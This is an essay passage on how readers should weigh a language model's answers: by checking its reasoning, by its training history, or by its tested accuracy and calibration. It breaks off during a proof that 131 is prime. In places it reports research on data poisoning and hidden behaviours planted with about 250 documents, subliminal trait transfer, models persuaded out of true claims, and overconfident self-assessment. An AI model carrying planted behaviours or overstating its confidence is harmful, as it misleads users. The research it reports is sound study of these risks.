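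Even if a developer trained a model only on true text, that would not show that the model's next answer is true. Developers can usually say only that the text came from reputable publishers, which is a weaker assurance because reputable publishers make mistakes.

### The genetic fallacy and the genetic heuristic

Judging a claim solely by where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to link smoking to cancer, and the tobacco industry later brought up the Nazis when other countries considered smoking bans. But a great deal of independent evidence shows that the link is real. Dismissing the stroke answer merely because the model learned from internet forums would be the same mistake, and so would accepting it merely because the model learned from medical journals.

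In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky begins by asking how judging a belief by its origin could be a fallacy, and what could make a belief reasonable except that a reliable process produced it. For example, people who cannot work through every possible continuation of a chess game may still trust a move suggested by the chess computer Deep Blue, because they understand how its program searches those continuations.

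Yudkowsky answers that the original cause of a belief is different from its current justification, which consists of all the evidence now known for and against it. Someone may first have believed a claim for a terrible reason and since found excellent ones. Chemists have so much experimental evidence for the benzene ring that it wouldn't matter if the idea had come from a fraudulent spiritualist. But where the evidence is less clear, Yudkowsky says, people do need to consider the source, giving experts more credence than laypeople and distrusting those with bad motives who can't offer independent arguments. The fallacy is to treat a claim's origin as decisive when there are other justifications to examine. Hal Finney, a commenter on the post, suggested the name *genetic heuristic* for legitimate appeals to origin. Another commenter observed that such appeals don't make an argument deductively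 valid but can raise or lower the probability of a claim.

Yudkowsky also advises people who discover that a source was bad to doubt everything they got from it, without assuming that the opposite is true, and to be suspicious if all of it still seems right. This is hard to do. One commenter, whose friend turned out to be a compulsive liar, remembered some of the friend's claims but not who had made them. The advice is harder still to follow with a language model. If a developer announces that a website in the training data was full of errors, readers usually can't tell which of the model's answers depend on it.

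People can use genetic reasoning against language models. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk 16 models out of well-established claims, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4, without offering evidence against them. Some of the newer models resisted social tactics such as appeals to friendship, but the newer models remained vulnerable to the argument that their convictions merely derived from training data. Typically they conceded the general point, applied it to the particular claim, and then gave the claim up or suspended judgment. This is a clear case of the genetic fallacy, because anyone can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 by counting pebbles, however a model came to output it. Sokol and colleagues counted a success if a model gave up a claim or suspended judgment in at least one of five attempts, so the result shows that models can make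 this mistake, not how often they do.

### Evidence that is neither necessary nor sufficient

Suppose a model trained on vetted texts gets 90% of a certain kind of question right, and one trained on unvetted texts gets 70% right. A reader who thinks an answer to such a question is equally likely to have come from either model should be 80% confident that it is correct. If the reader then learns which model produced it, that confidence should rise to 90% for the first model or fall to 70% for the second.

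Vetted training text is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer here, because the model trained on unvetted text is right 70% of the time and the model trained on vetted text is right only 90% of the time. But knowing which model gave an answer could change what the reader does. Suppose acting on a wrong answer would do four times as much harm as acting on a right one would do good. Acting is then worthwhile only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right, so the reader should act on an answer from the model trained on vetted text but not on one from the other model.

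The difference shrinks once the reader has better evidence. For example, 95% of correct answers and only 5% of wrong ones might pass a check, whichever model they came from. An answer that passed would then be 99.4% likely to be right if it came from the model trained on vetted texts and 97.8% likely if it came from the other, so the gap would fall from 20 percentage points to less than two. The gap would disappear if the check were conclusive, as with the benzene ring, and would stay at 20 points if the reader couldn't check anything.

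The example slightly overstates the value of training history. Somebody must have found the 90% and 70% figures by counting correct answers, which is a track record. A reader who had those counts would not need to know which model was trained on vetted texts. Training history would be useful in its own right if nobody had tested the models on this kind of question and the reader had to predict from the training data which would do better. Because the figures are invented, they can't show how well such predictions work in practice.

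### The same test for derivations and citations

A derivation isn't necessary for a correct answer, since the model could have replied "83" with no working and still been right. A valid derivation isn't sufficient either, because the division in the stroke answer would be correct even if the 30% were false. Likewise, a model may give the right figure without citing anything, or accurately cite a real trial whose result was a fluke.

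Defenders of the first position could reply that a *sound* derivation guarantees its conclusion, whereas no training history guarantees anything. This is true, but readers can't directly observe whether most premises are true. They have only a derivation that seems valid and premises that have survived some checking. A derivation that passes a careful check is almost certain to be sound in arithmetic, but it may well not be when it generalizes from one trial to patients in general.

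Anyone who dismissed training history for being neither necessary nor sufficient for truth would also have to dismiss the trial report, and track records too, since Fred's was excellent when he made up the story about Barney. The negative argument rules out treating a model's training history as proof, or as a requirement for proof, but it doesn't show that readers should judge answers by their arguments instead. For that, either readers would have to learn more from checking the argument than from the training history, with a manageable amount of effort, or the training history would have to add little once they had checked the argument. Yudkowsky's case for screening off is an attempt to show the second of these, and its strength depends on how much of the argument a reader can check.

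## Second position: how a model was made is still evidence

Yudkowsky's case for ignoring the author holds only as far as the reader can check the argument, and readers check little of what a language model tells them. Someone who opens the trial report behind the stroke answer has probably accepted several other claims from the same conversation, about side effects or dosage, without checking them. Karnatak and colleagues describe professionals doing much the same when they base their own reasoning on generated claims and summaries. Those claims work as testimony, whatever the program's designers intended. People who hold the second position say that anyone relying on testimony should want to know about its source, which for a language model means knowing how it was trained.

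### Good reasons at second hand

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a person can have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe a claim.

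B's reasons support the view that A knows the subject, but Hardwig denies that they are evidence for the claim itself. On his view, the case against laetrile, a supposed cancer cure, gets no stronger when a layperson learns that cancer researchers have studied it. A chain of people relying on one another must also end with somebody who has the evidence. Yudkowsky uses the word "evidence" differently and would count an expert's belief as evidence, but Hardwig says most of his argument requires only that B's reasons depend on A's.

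Laypeople often can't remove this dependence by working harder. They may lack the training to carry out the inquiry, judge its merits or even understand the result. Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus and doubts that he could ever possess the evidence for relativity. He rejects Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself, at least as a general policy, because someone who always followed it would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. Asking a second expert about the first is sensible, but the layperson then relies on the second expert too.

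Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and it took a group another 60 to analyse a third of it. The team measured some 300,000 events to isolate the 47 it wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper, and none could have made the theoretical revisions the result might require. A reader who opens a primary source therefore gets closer to the evidence but still takes a good deal on trust.

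Hardwig also argues that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. An expert's character matters less to other experts, because they can test the arguments and will find the biased ones. The first position suits readers with enough expertise to test the model's arguments, which most people who ask a model about strokes lack.

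Hardwig's formula is hard to apply to a language model, because he defines experts by the sustained inquiry they have carried out, and the model has run no trial. If the 30% figure has a sound basis, it came through the training text from the trial's investigators. It could just as well have come from whoever wrote the advertisement. A citation gives the reader a place to look for the figure's origin. Without one, the reader has only general information about the model, including how it was trained.

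Hardwig acknowledges a gap in his account. He treats finding the best expert as a separate, practical problem, and says that when the best experts disagree, a layperson must suspend belief or choose on some non-rational basis. A patient can at least ask other doctors. The nearest equivalent for language models is a group that tests them and supplies a track record.

### Where the source should count

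In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Michele Loi (2026) considers the reverse question of how AI systems should treat the sources of the arguments they evaluate. In his view, a system is right to ignore the source when it can inspect a claim directly, as with a proof or a demonstration whose methods are open. When it must take the claim as testimony, the speaker's expertise and incentives are evidence that it should not ignore. He thinks most of what AI systems encounter is testimony.

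A speaker's expected position can be evidence too. If a conservative policy institute argues for a carbon tax, its argument may be stronger evidence for the tax than the same argument from an environmental group, because the institute had reasons not to make it. The inference is fragile, since the attribution may be false or the institute may have lost nothing by conceding the point, and admitting a weakness is a well-known way to win over an audience. Something similar could apply to a language model. Suppose the manufacturer of the stroke drug trained a model to answer patients' questions, and the model gave the reduction as 15% when the company advertised 30%. A reader who knew who had trained the model would have more reason to believe the lower figure than one who didn't.

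Loi's distinction is most useful when applied to single claims, because one answer can contain claims of both kinds. In the stroke answer, the reader can check the division, so the model's training history is irrelevant to it. The 30% is testimony until the reader opens the report, and still partly testimony afterwards, because the reader did not watch the investigators count the strokes.

Experiments suggest that AI systems do not judge a statement separately from its source. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models make 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements on 24 topics. According to *LLM judgement*, a University of Zurich news report on the study, agreement between the models fell substantially when the researchers attached fictional sources to the same texts. All four models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek,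 rated statements lower when they were attributed to "a person from China". With that label, one model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%, and its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. Loi suspects that in the clearest cases, the mismatch between speaker and opinion mattered more than nationality.

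Loi first explored this idea in 26 test runs, in which models rated the strength of a policy argument and then rated the identical text when it was attributed to different named sources. One argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt scored 0.65 with no source and 0.60 when attributed to a Social Democratic leader, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. In another run, an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when attributed to a fiscal conservative, because he seemed to have given something up by supporting it. The model wrote at the end of one conversation that only an argument's reasoning and evidence should count, and at the end of another that considering the source was important, but it never explained when each rule applied.

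He then ran a preregistered study, meaning that he published the design before collecting the data. It used six fixed texts, two on each of three subjects (American AI policy, German public debt and Swiss nuclear energy), with the two texts taking opposite sides. Five chat systems and one specialised evaluator rated each text under paired sources, in separate requests so that earlier ratings could not influence later ones. This produced 2,976 usable ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The result he puts first came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol:

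| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The change of name raised one argument's rating by 0.28 and lowered the other's by 0.02. The difference between these effects, 0.30, measures how much the source's influence depended on what the text said. If the model had simply rated texts from College Republicans higher, both arguments should have gained about the same amount from that name. If the national security text had simply been weaker, it should have scored lower by about the same amount under both names.

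Three of the chat systems showed effects larger than 0.05 on both the German and the Swiss subjects. GPT-4o and the specialised evaluator stayed below 0.05 on every pair. Loi had no ratings without a named source, so he can't tell whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating of the national security argument or the other name raised it. He also didn't vary expertise, familiarity and expected position separately. His best explanation for the prominent cases is a mismatch between source and opinion, but he doesn't claim to have isolated it.

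The study concerns models judging human sources, so it isn't direct evidence about people judging models, but it does show a risk in the second position. In the written assessments Loi examined, models gave an argument a lower score because they doubted that a group would really have made it. A reader who has heard that a model learned from internet forums could make the same mistake and distrust its long division. Loi proposes that AI systems judge the source separately from the argument and follow explicit rules about when a source matters. These rules should be open to challenge and apply equally to all sides.

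A smaller result fits his distinction. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports that telling a model that a proposed answer was its own raised the answer's reliability rating by about 0.10 points on a scale from 1 to 7. In a separate comparison using wrong answers, the label made no difference, and models corrected every error. Those errors were presumably easy to spot, so the results might differ for harder ones.

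### The process behind the words

TsviBT's essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* denies that the thought behind a text stops mattering once we have the text, and it makes a stronger claim than Loi does. TsviBT argues that when a person asserts something, others can trace the claim back to whoever first vouched for it. He describes language model text as a set of unsourced summaries of what people seem to agree on, with nobody behind them to question. He thinks this would remain a problem even if models turned out to have minds, because a person who posts a model's text is still not giving their own testimony.

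One commenter replied that most writing is about the world, and that what matters is how well it matches the world. If a future model wrote a proof and the proof assistant Lean confirmed that it established something the commenter cared about, the commenter would consider it worth reading whoever wrote it, and said the same of predictions from a model that had outperformed human experts on similar questions. TsviBT largely agreed, but thought the reply left out people who make claims that are hard to verify and stake their reputations on them. Their positions are closer than the essay's title suggests. In both of the commenter's examples, readers have more than the speaker's word to rely on, because they can inspect the proof and look at the model's track record.

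Sometimes how a statement was produced matters even when the reader has verified every word of it. The Monty Hall problem, raised in the discussion under the essay, is an example. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host then opens another door, and there is no car behind it. The remaining door has a two-thirds chance of hiding the car if the host knew where it was and was always going to open an unchosen door without it, but a one-half chance if he opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to miss the car. The contestant can see that the open door hides no car, but needs to know the host's rule to work out the odds.

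A cited trial can work like the open door. Suppose a trial of a worthless drug has a 5% chance of looking favourable by luck, and a trial of an effective drug has an 80% chance. A model that picks a trial without regard to its result is 16 times as likely to cite a favourable one if the drug works than if it doesn't. Now suppose there are ten trials, and the model has learned to cite a favourable one whenever it can. It will find one about 40% of the time for a worthless drug and almost always for an effective one, so a favourable citation is only about 2.5 times as likely if the drug works. A reader who began with even odds should end up 94% confident that the drug works in the first case and 71% in the second, even though in both cases the trial report is genuine and the model describes it accurately.

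I think this is the best argument for the second position, because it still holds when everything in the answer passes a check. How useful it is in practice depends on whether anyone can find out which habit a model has.

### Can a program testify at all?

*Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) describes a standard view on which only humans testify. On that view, a language model is an instrument, like a thermometer. Sanford Goldberg, whose story of Fred and Barney appeared earlier, wrote in 2013 that reliance on a thermometer is only as good as the user's own grounds for it, such as its "observed track record" or reasons for trusting the manufacturer. He later accepted that the norms instrument makers follow also give users legitimate expectations.

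The maker of an instrument like a thermometer may vouch for its general accuracy but not for a particular reading, whereas a speaker who says that the clinic is open vouches for that claim. Freiman and Miller respond to this distinction with an example in which a chain of neighbours shouts a wife's message to her husband in the street. The neighbours vouch only for passing the message on correctly, but the husband still receives testimony.

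Elizabeth Fricker has called automated railway announcements "fake testimony", but she thought that a traveller who discovers that a machine is speaking has no less reason to believe it, because what matters is that the announcement relays something known. Her talk *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023) extended the label to Siri and ChatGPT, which imitate acts of communication without performing them. An announcement system takes its train times from the railway's own records, whereas nothing in ordinary pre-training guarantees a similar link between what people know and what a model outputs, though she may not have intended this contrast. A listener therefore has to ask how well the model's training approximated such a link.

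Freiman and Miller propose a middle way called *quasi-testimony*. A machine produces quasi-testimony when its makers designed its output to resemble testimony and the output meets standards close to those a human speaker would have to meet in the same setting. They also discuss machines designed to mislead. A call-centre system may tell callers that they are third in line because its designers expect that number to keep people waiting, and car makers set speedometers to read high. The machines themselves have no intent to deceive, and a user can detect the deception only by testing the machine or learning about its makers.

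Freiman (2024) suggests calling output "AI-testimony" when it makes a claim, no human besides the recipient is directly involved in generating or delivering it, and it seems to the recipient like a person's. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) models AI systems as testifiers and compares choosing among them to choosing among human experts. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's output can justify belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for it.

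The reader with the stroke answer doesn't need to settle this, because training history is relevant on all of these views. If the model is an instrument, its maker and its past performance are grounds for relying on it, though a good enough track record could replace training history. If it is a kind of speaker, its competence and honesty matter, and training shaped both. If Sparrow and colleagues are right, the reader needs to know which company stands behind the answer.

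### What one answer cannot reveal

Agreement between language models that learned from the same text may be weak evidence, like agreement between the two friends who heard the same radio forecast. Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the answer is 98.5% likely to be correct. If all three repeat the same source, it is still only 80% likely. The answers might look identical in both cases. Training histories would help a reader judge which case is closer to the truth, although readers can safely assume some overlap even without disclosure, because large developers draw heavily on the public web.

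Someone can also plant material in training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that around 250 malicious documents were enough to give models a hidden behaviour. The number hardly changed between small models and ones about twenty times larger, though the larger ones had trained on far more clean text. The behaviour was harmless, and the researchers left open whether more dangerous ones would be as easy to plant. Still, a developer who says that 99.99% of the training text came from good sources has not ruled out a planted behaviour.

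Alber, Yang and colleagues found something similar in medicine in the same year. Replacing 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation made it more likely to produce harmful medical errors, yet it did as well as an uncorrupted model on standard medical tests. Someone who knew the training history would have had a reason for caution that the test scores didn't provide. But the researchers also built a program that compared a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships, and it caught more than 90% of the harmful content. It worked without any knowledge of the training data, as people who hold the first position would have predicted.

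A model can acquire traits that nobody deliberately put into its training data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a model trained on text generated by another model can pick up that model's traits, even when the text has no visible connection with them. The traits ranged from a fondness for owls to harmful tendencies. Filtering out every apparent reference to a trait did not stop the transfer. The effect mostly disappeared unless the two models had the same or closely matched starting points.

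This finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge a model by reading its training data, since a careful inspector could read every line and find nothing wrong. Training history is still useful, though. An inspector who knew which model had generated the text, and that the new model came from the same family, would know to test for the older model's faults. The important evidence in such a case is the model's ancestry, which the documents alone don't reveal. Training history can also show whether a model had already seen the questions in a test, which affects how far its score can be trusted.

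### What outsiders can find out

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025, covering both pre-training and post-training. Developers use it to list the main public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, to describe licensed and user data in general terms, and to name any AI models that generated synthetic training text. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

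A reader could use two such summaries to see that two models drew on the same websites, or that one learned partly from another's output. This would help the reader judge how much weight to give the models' agreement and whether one may have inherited traits from another. But a list of large domains doesn't identify individual documents, so it would not reveal 250 planted ones or the forum post behind the "30%".

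The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average in the 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index measures openness, so a high score doesn't mean that the data was good, and a low score isn't evidence that a particular answer is false. But the low average is a practical problem for the second position, because the evidence readers would need to weigh is mostly unavailable for the models that most of them use.

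Tracing tools come closest to connecting an answer with its origin. With OLMoTrace, a reader might find that the sentence about a 30% reduction appears word for word in an advertisement in an open model's training data. The match would not prove that the advertisement influenced the answer, and failing to find a match would prove little, because a model can paraphrase what it learned. Even a perfect trace would leave the reader with another document to assess, as a citation does, but it could reveal more about the model. If the trace led to an advertisement, the reader would have grounds to doubt everything else the model had said about the drug, including claims without a source.

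## Third position: rely on tested performance

People who hold the third position would judge a language model by how often it has been right, much as people rely on thermometers without being able to explain how they work. A reader can do this even if they can't follow the model's argument or find out how its developer trained it.

### Justification without explanation

The philosophical theory behind this position is *reliabilism*. Its simplest form is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain that process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, borrow an example from Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory. If today's good espresso came from a reliable machine, rather than by luck from an unreliable one, tomorrow's is likely to be good too.

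Durán and Formanek apply the idea to computer simulations, which may run more steps than anyone could inspect. Under their *computational reliabilism*, researchers can justifiably believe a result if the simulation is reliable. Four kinds of evidence help show whether it is: checks of the program against its equations and real-world measurements, agreement between differently built models, the past successes and failures of the methods, and expert knowledge.

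Traditional reliabilists don't require anyone to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods they used to judge it. Anyone who cites a language model's test score should therefore be ready to defend the test. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends, so the sceptic's regress returns. Marchal and colleagues, who require AI agents to be competent, also accept that a system can give justified outputs without understanding truth, if it reliably tracks truth.

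In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and treats a track record as only part of the evidence for reliability. His other indicators include how developers collected and curated the data, whether the program fits accepted science, and whether other researchers have tested and debated its results. He concedes that he has no complete answer to how to weigh indicators that conflict.

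Durán's main example is a program that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 ID photographs. It scored about 95% on a standard measure of how well it told the groups apart. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was real. Durán argues that they still had no justification for judging someone a criminal by their face, since criminality depends on laws and social circumstances.

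A defender of tested performance could reply that the test was too narrow. Durán himself doubts that the program would keep its score on a larger and more varied set of photographs, so such a test might have exposed the program's flaws. That seems right, but background knowledge about crime gave people a reason to distrust the 95% score before anyone had run one.

### What a layperson can learn about an expert

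Hardwig left open how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that could help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman doubts that laypeople can often judge the arguments directly. Many premises are *esoteric*, meaning only someone in the field can tell whether they are true. Laypeople also struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and they rarely know the counterevidence. Few readers of the stroke answer could tell whether the investigators properly handled patients who dropped out of the trial. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, rejects Goldman's project but agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling such disputes for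 themselves.

Laypeople can sometimes learn from an argument indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. A reader could have two language models debate and look for the same pattern. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge because skilled debaters can produce them. Almost any current language model can produce them too.

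When experts rely on one another, their agreement adds little evidence, and the same is true of models that learned from the same text. Goldman shows that agreement can be worthless even if the second expert doesn't copy every opinion of the first. If one model repeats 90% of another's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, its agreement adds no evidence that an answer is right.

The closest things models have to credentials are exam results and ratings from organisations that test them. These may reveal less about a model than about a person. Karnatak and colleagues describe a "jagged frontier", where models perform impressively on some tasks and fail unexpectedly on closely related ones. A model that passes a medical exam may therefore lack abilities that people would take for granted in a doctor who had passed it.

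On interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Research funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for research funded by drug companies. Readers of the stroke trial should therefore check who paid for it. Similarly, people have some reason to prefer an outside tester's scores for a model to those its developer publishes.

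Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, though it isn't obvious how a layperson could tell whether an expert's answers are right. He replies that a claim only experts can assess at first can later become easy for anyone to check. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things presumably has a special method, even if nobody else understands it. Luck is an especially poor explanation when there were thousands of possible answers.

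Goldman points out that jurors usually can't look up an expert witness's past successes. A language model is much easier to test, because anyone with access can ask it thousands of questions. But the results apply only to the version tested. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a developer's updates may change both the quality of a model's answers and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

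### Accuracy and calibration in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, tests factual recall in fields including health, law and science. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong. It declined to answer the rest or got them partly right.

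Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 11% wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest. These figures imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, about 93% of its answers were right, compared with 76% for Claude Fable 5.1, even though Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right overall.

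These percentages probably understate accuracy on everyday questions, because the testers removed questions that had become too easy. Models have also improved quickly. In spring 2026, the highest net score reported by Artificial Analysis was 33, on an earlier version of the test where most models score higher.

A model's stated confidence might help a reader decide which answers to doubt, which overall accuracy can't do. A model is *calibrated* if the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other level of confidence. Calibration alone isn't enough, though. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

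The *Brier score* rewards a model for being calibrated and for separating its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the total, while a right one adds 0.01. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses on four-option questions and honestly states 25% confidence should score 0.1875.

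*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best reported score, 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than honest guessing, though several of them were reasonably accurate. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the study. This result suggests that readers can't safely assume that models from one family are similarly reliable, although Goldman thought it plausible that people trained by proven experts would have similar expertise. All the models tested are now some way behind the best.

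Newer models can still be badly overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. The researchers removed unsuitable problems, leaving 87. On average, the model gave itself a 61.7% chance of success on these, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Choosing the problems this way probably exaggerated the gap, since the list would favour problems whose difficulty the model had underestimated.

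The model's confidence was still useful for ranking the conjectures. The model resolved four of the 17 to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly have started with the 17, but would have been wrong to expect success on most of them.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that the calibration of a model's stated confidence may carry over poorly to specialised subjects. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five of six models either was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. It mainly indicated which model had answered, because some models were consistently more confident than others. The paper also cites research by Xie and colleagues, who found that training models to imitate examples tends to produce calibrated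 confidence, while training them with rewards tends to produce overconfidence. So even a reader who relies only on performance may find training history useful for deciding how seriously to take a model's "90% sure".

### Which track record applies

A model that is right 95% of the time overall may be right on 99% of the common questions that make up nine-tenths of a test and on only 59% of the rest:

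0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%

The rare questions account for 82% of its mistakes. Someone who asks a rare question and relies on the overall figure will be far too confident in the answer. This is the *reference-class problem*, in which every answer belongs to many classes with different success rates and the reader has to decide which rate to use.

Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the *generality problem*. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Conee and Feldman describe a woman called Smith who looks through a window and recognises a maple tree. She formed her belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and by recognising a distinctive leaf, which is more reliable. She also identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people generally do badly, though here the obstruction is glass. Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilism is "radically incomplete" without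 a principled way to choose among these descriptions of how she formed her belief, and that none of the proposed ways works.

The stroke answer can similarly be classed as an answer from a particular model, a medical answer, a claim about a drug trial or a claim containing an exact percentage. A reader doesn't need a rule that covers every possible belief, and could reasonably use the narrowest class with enough test questions. But narrow classes rarely contain many. A test with 1,000 questions might include five about stroke trials, and a model that is right only half the time on such questions would get at least four of the five right about 19% of the time.

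A model's accuracy can differ greatly between classes of question. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models questions about invented financial documents, with the relevant files hidden among others. Accuracy ranged from 92% to 100% on questions that needed two linked look-ups, but from 38% to 71% on those that needed five. The test had only seven five-step questions, each asked three times, and some of the paper's conclusions depended on how the grading program marked the answers.

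Calibration varies between classes as well. On an easier chart-reading quiz in the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. On the hidden-document questions, it was right only 78.9% of the time, and Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. A reader who had learned from the quiz to trust its confidence would have been misled on those questions.

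Performance can also vary from place to place. Durán describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States but often disagreed with local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. Even if the doctors were sometimes wrong, a Danish hospital would have been unwise to rely on American results.

Knowing how a model was trained can help a reader choose the right class. Kalai and colleagues' theorem suggests that a model will be weakest on arbitrary facts that appeared only once in its training text. Readers can't usually count how often a fact appeared, but they can guess that a recent trial of an obscure drug is more likely to fall into the weak tenth than a famous trial of aspirin.

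### Test questions the model has already seen

A test score can also mislead if the model's training text included the questions and answers. Suppose it included 400 of a test's 1,000 questions, with their answers. The model gets 98% of those right from memory and 70% of the other 600, for a total of 81.2%. Someone who asks a new question of the same kind should expect a 70% chance of a correct answer. The memorised answers are still useful to anyone who asks one of those 400 questions, but they are little evidence of how well the model answers others.

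Anyone who knew which questions were in the training text could leave them out and recover the 70%. But that requires knowing part of the training history, so people can't always interpret a track record without knowing something about how a model was made. Removing exact copies may not be enough, because the model could have learned the same answers from a paraphrase.

Testers can avoid much of this problem by writing new questions or keeping them private. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, continually collects new problems from coding competitions. For *ConfidenceBench*, the first author wrote all 200 questions without help from a language model and kept them private. When Artificial Analysis launched the new version of its test, it compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower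 on average, so there was no sign that publication had inflated them.

Open conjectures should be safer still, because a model has no published solution to memorise. But Khaitan and colleagues had to audit the list to discover that other mathematicians' work had already settled six of the original 100 problems, five of which the model had wrongly listed as open.

A question about something that happens after a model's release, like Goldman's eclipse, doesn't need such an audit. But a model that does well on future events or new mathematics may still get the results of old drug trials wrong. To check how well it answers questions about established facts, readers need private tests, and the questions may not stay private for long. To get answers, ffrench-Constant and colleagues had to send their questions to the developers' own systems. Such questions could end up in later training data, depending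 on what the developers do with them.

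## How far can a derivation be checked without trusting the model?

A derivation can sometimes settle a single answer by itself, even if nobody has tested the model that gave it. A track record takes many past answers to build, and even a good one leaves some doubt about the next answer. Checking a derivation works best in arithmetic, where a reader can repeat every step. It gets harder as the argument depends more on ordinary language and disputed facts.

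### A certificate for 131

Suppose a model answers that 131 is prime, meaning that only 1 and 131 divide it exactly. As evidence, it gives the factorisation 130 = 2 × 5 × 13 and the remainders that some powers of 2 leave on division by 131. A reader can work out the remainders by hand, because the remainder of a product can be found by multiplying the two numbers' remainders and dividing by 131 again.

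| Power | Working | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 1,024 = 7 × 131 + 107 | 107 |
| 2^13 | 8,192 = 62 × 131 + 70 | 70 |
| 2^20 | 107 × 107 = 11,449 = 87 × 131 + 52 | 52 |
| 2^26 | 52 × 64 = 3,328 = 25 × 131 + 53 | 53 |
| 2^52 | 53 × 53 = 2,809 = 21 × 131 + 58 | 58 |
| 2^65 | 58 × 70 = 4,060 = 30 × 131 + 130 | 130 |
| 2^130 | 130 × 130 = 16,900 = 129 × 131 + 1 | 1 |

The proof uses only four of these lines. They show that 2^130 leaves a remainder of 1 and that 2^65, 2^26 and 2^10 do not. The exponents 65, 26 and 10 are 130 divided by each of its prime factors, 2, 5 and 13.

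Let k be the smallest positive exponent for which 2^k leaves a remainder of 1. The remainders repeat every k steps, so k must divide 130. If k were smaller than 130, it would also divide 65, 26 or 10, so 2^65, 2^26 or 2^10 would leave 1 too. None of these powers does, so k is 130.

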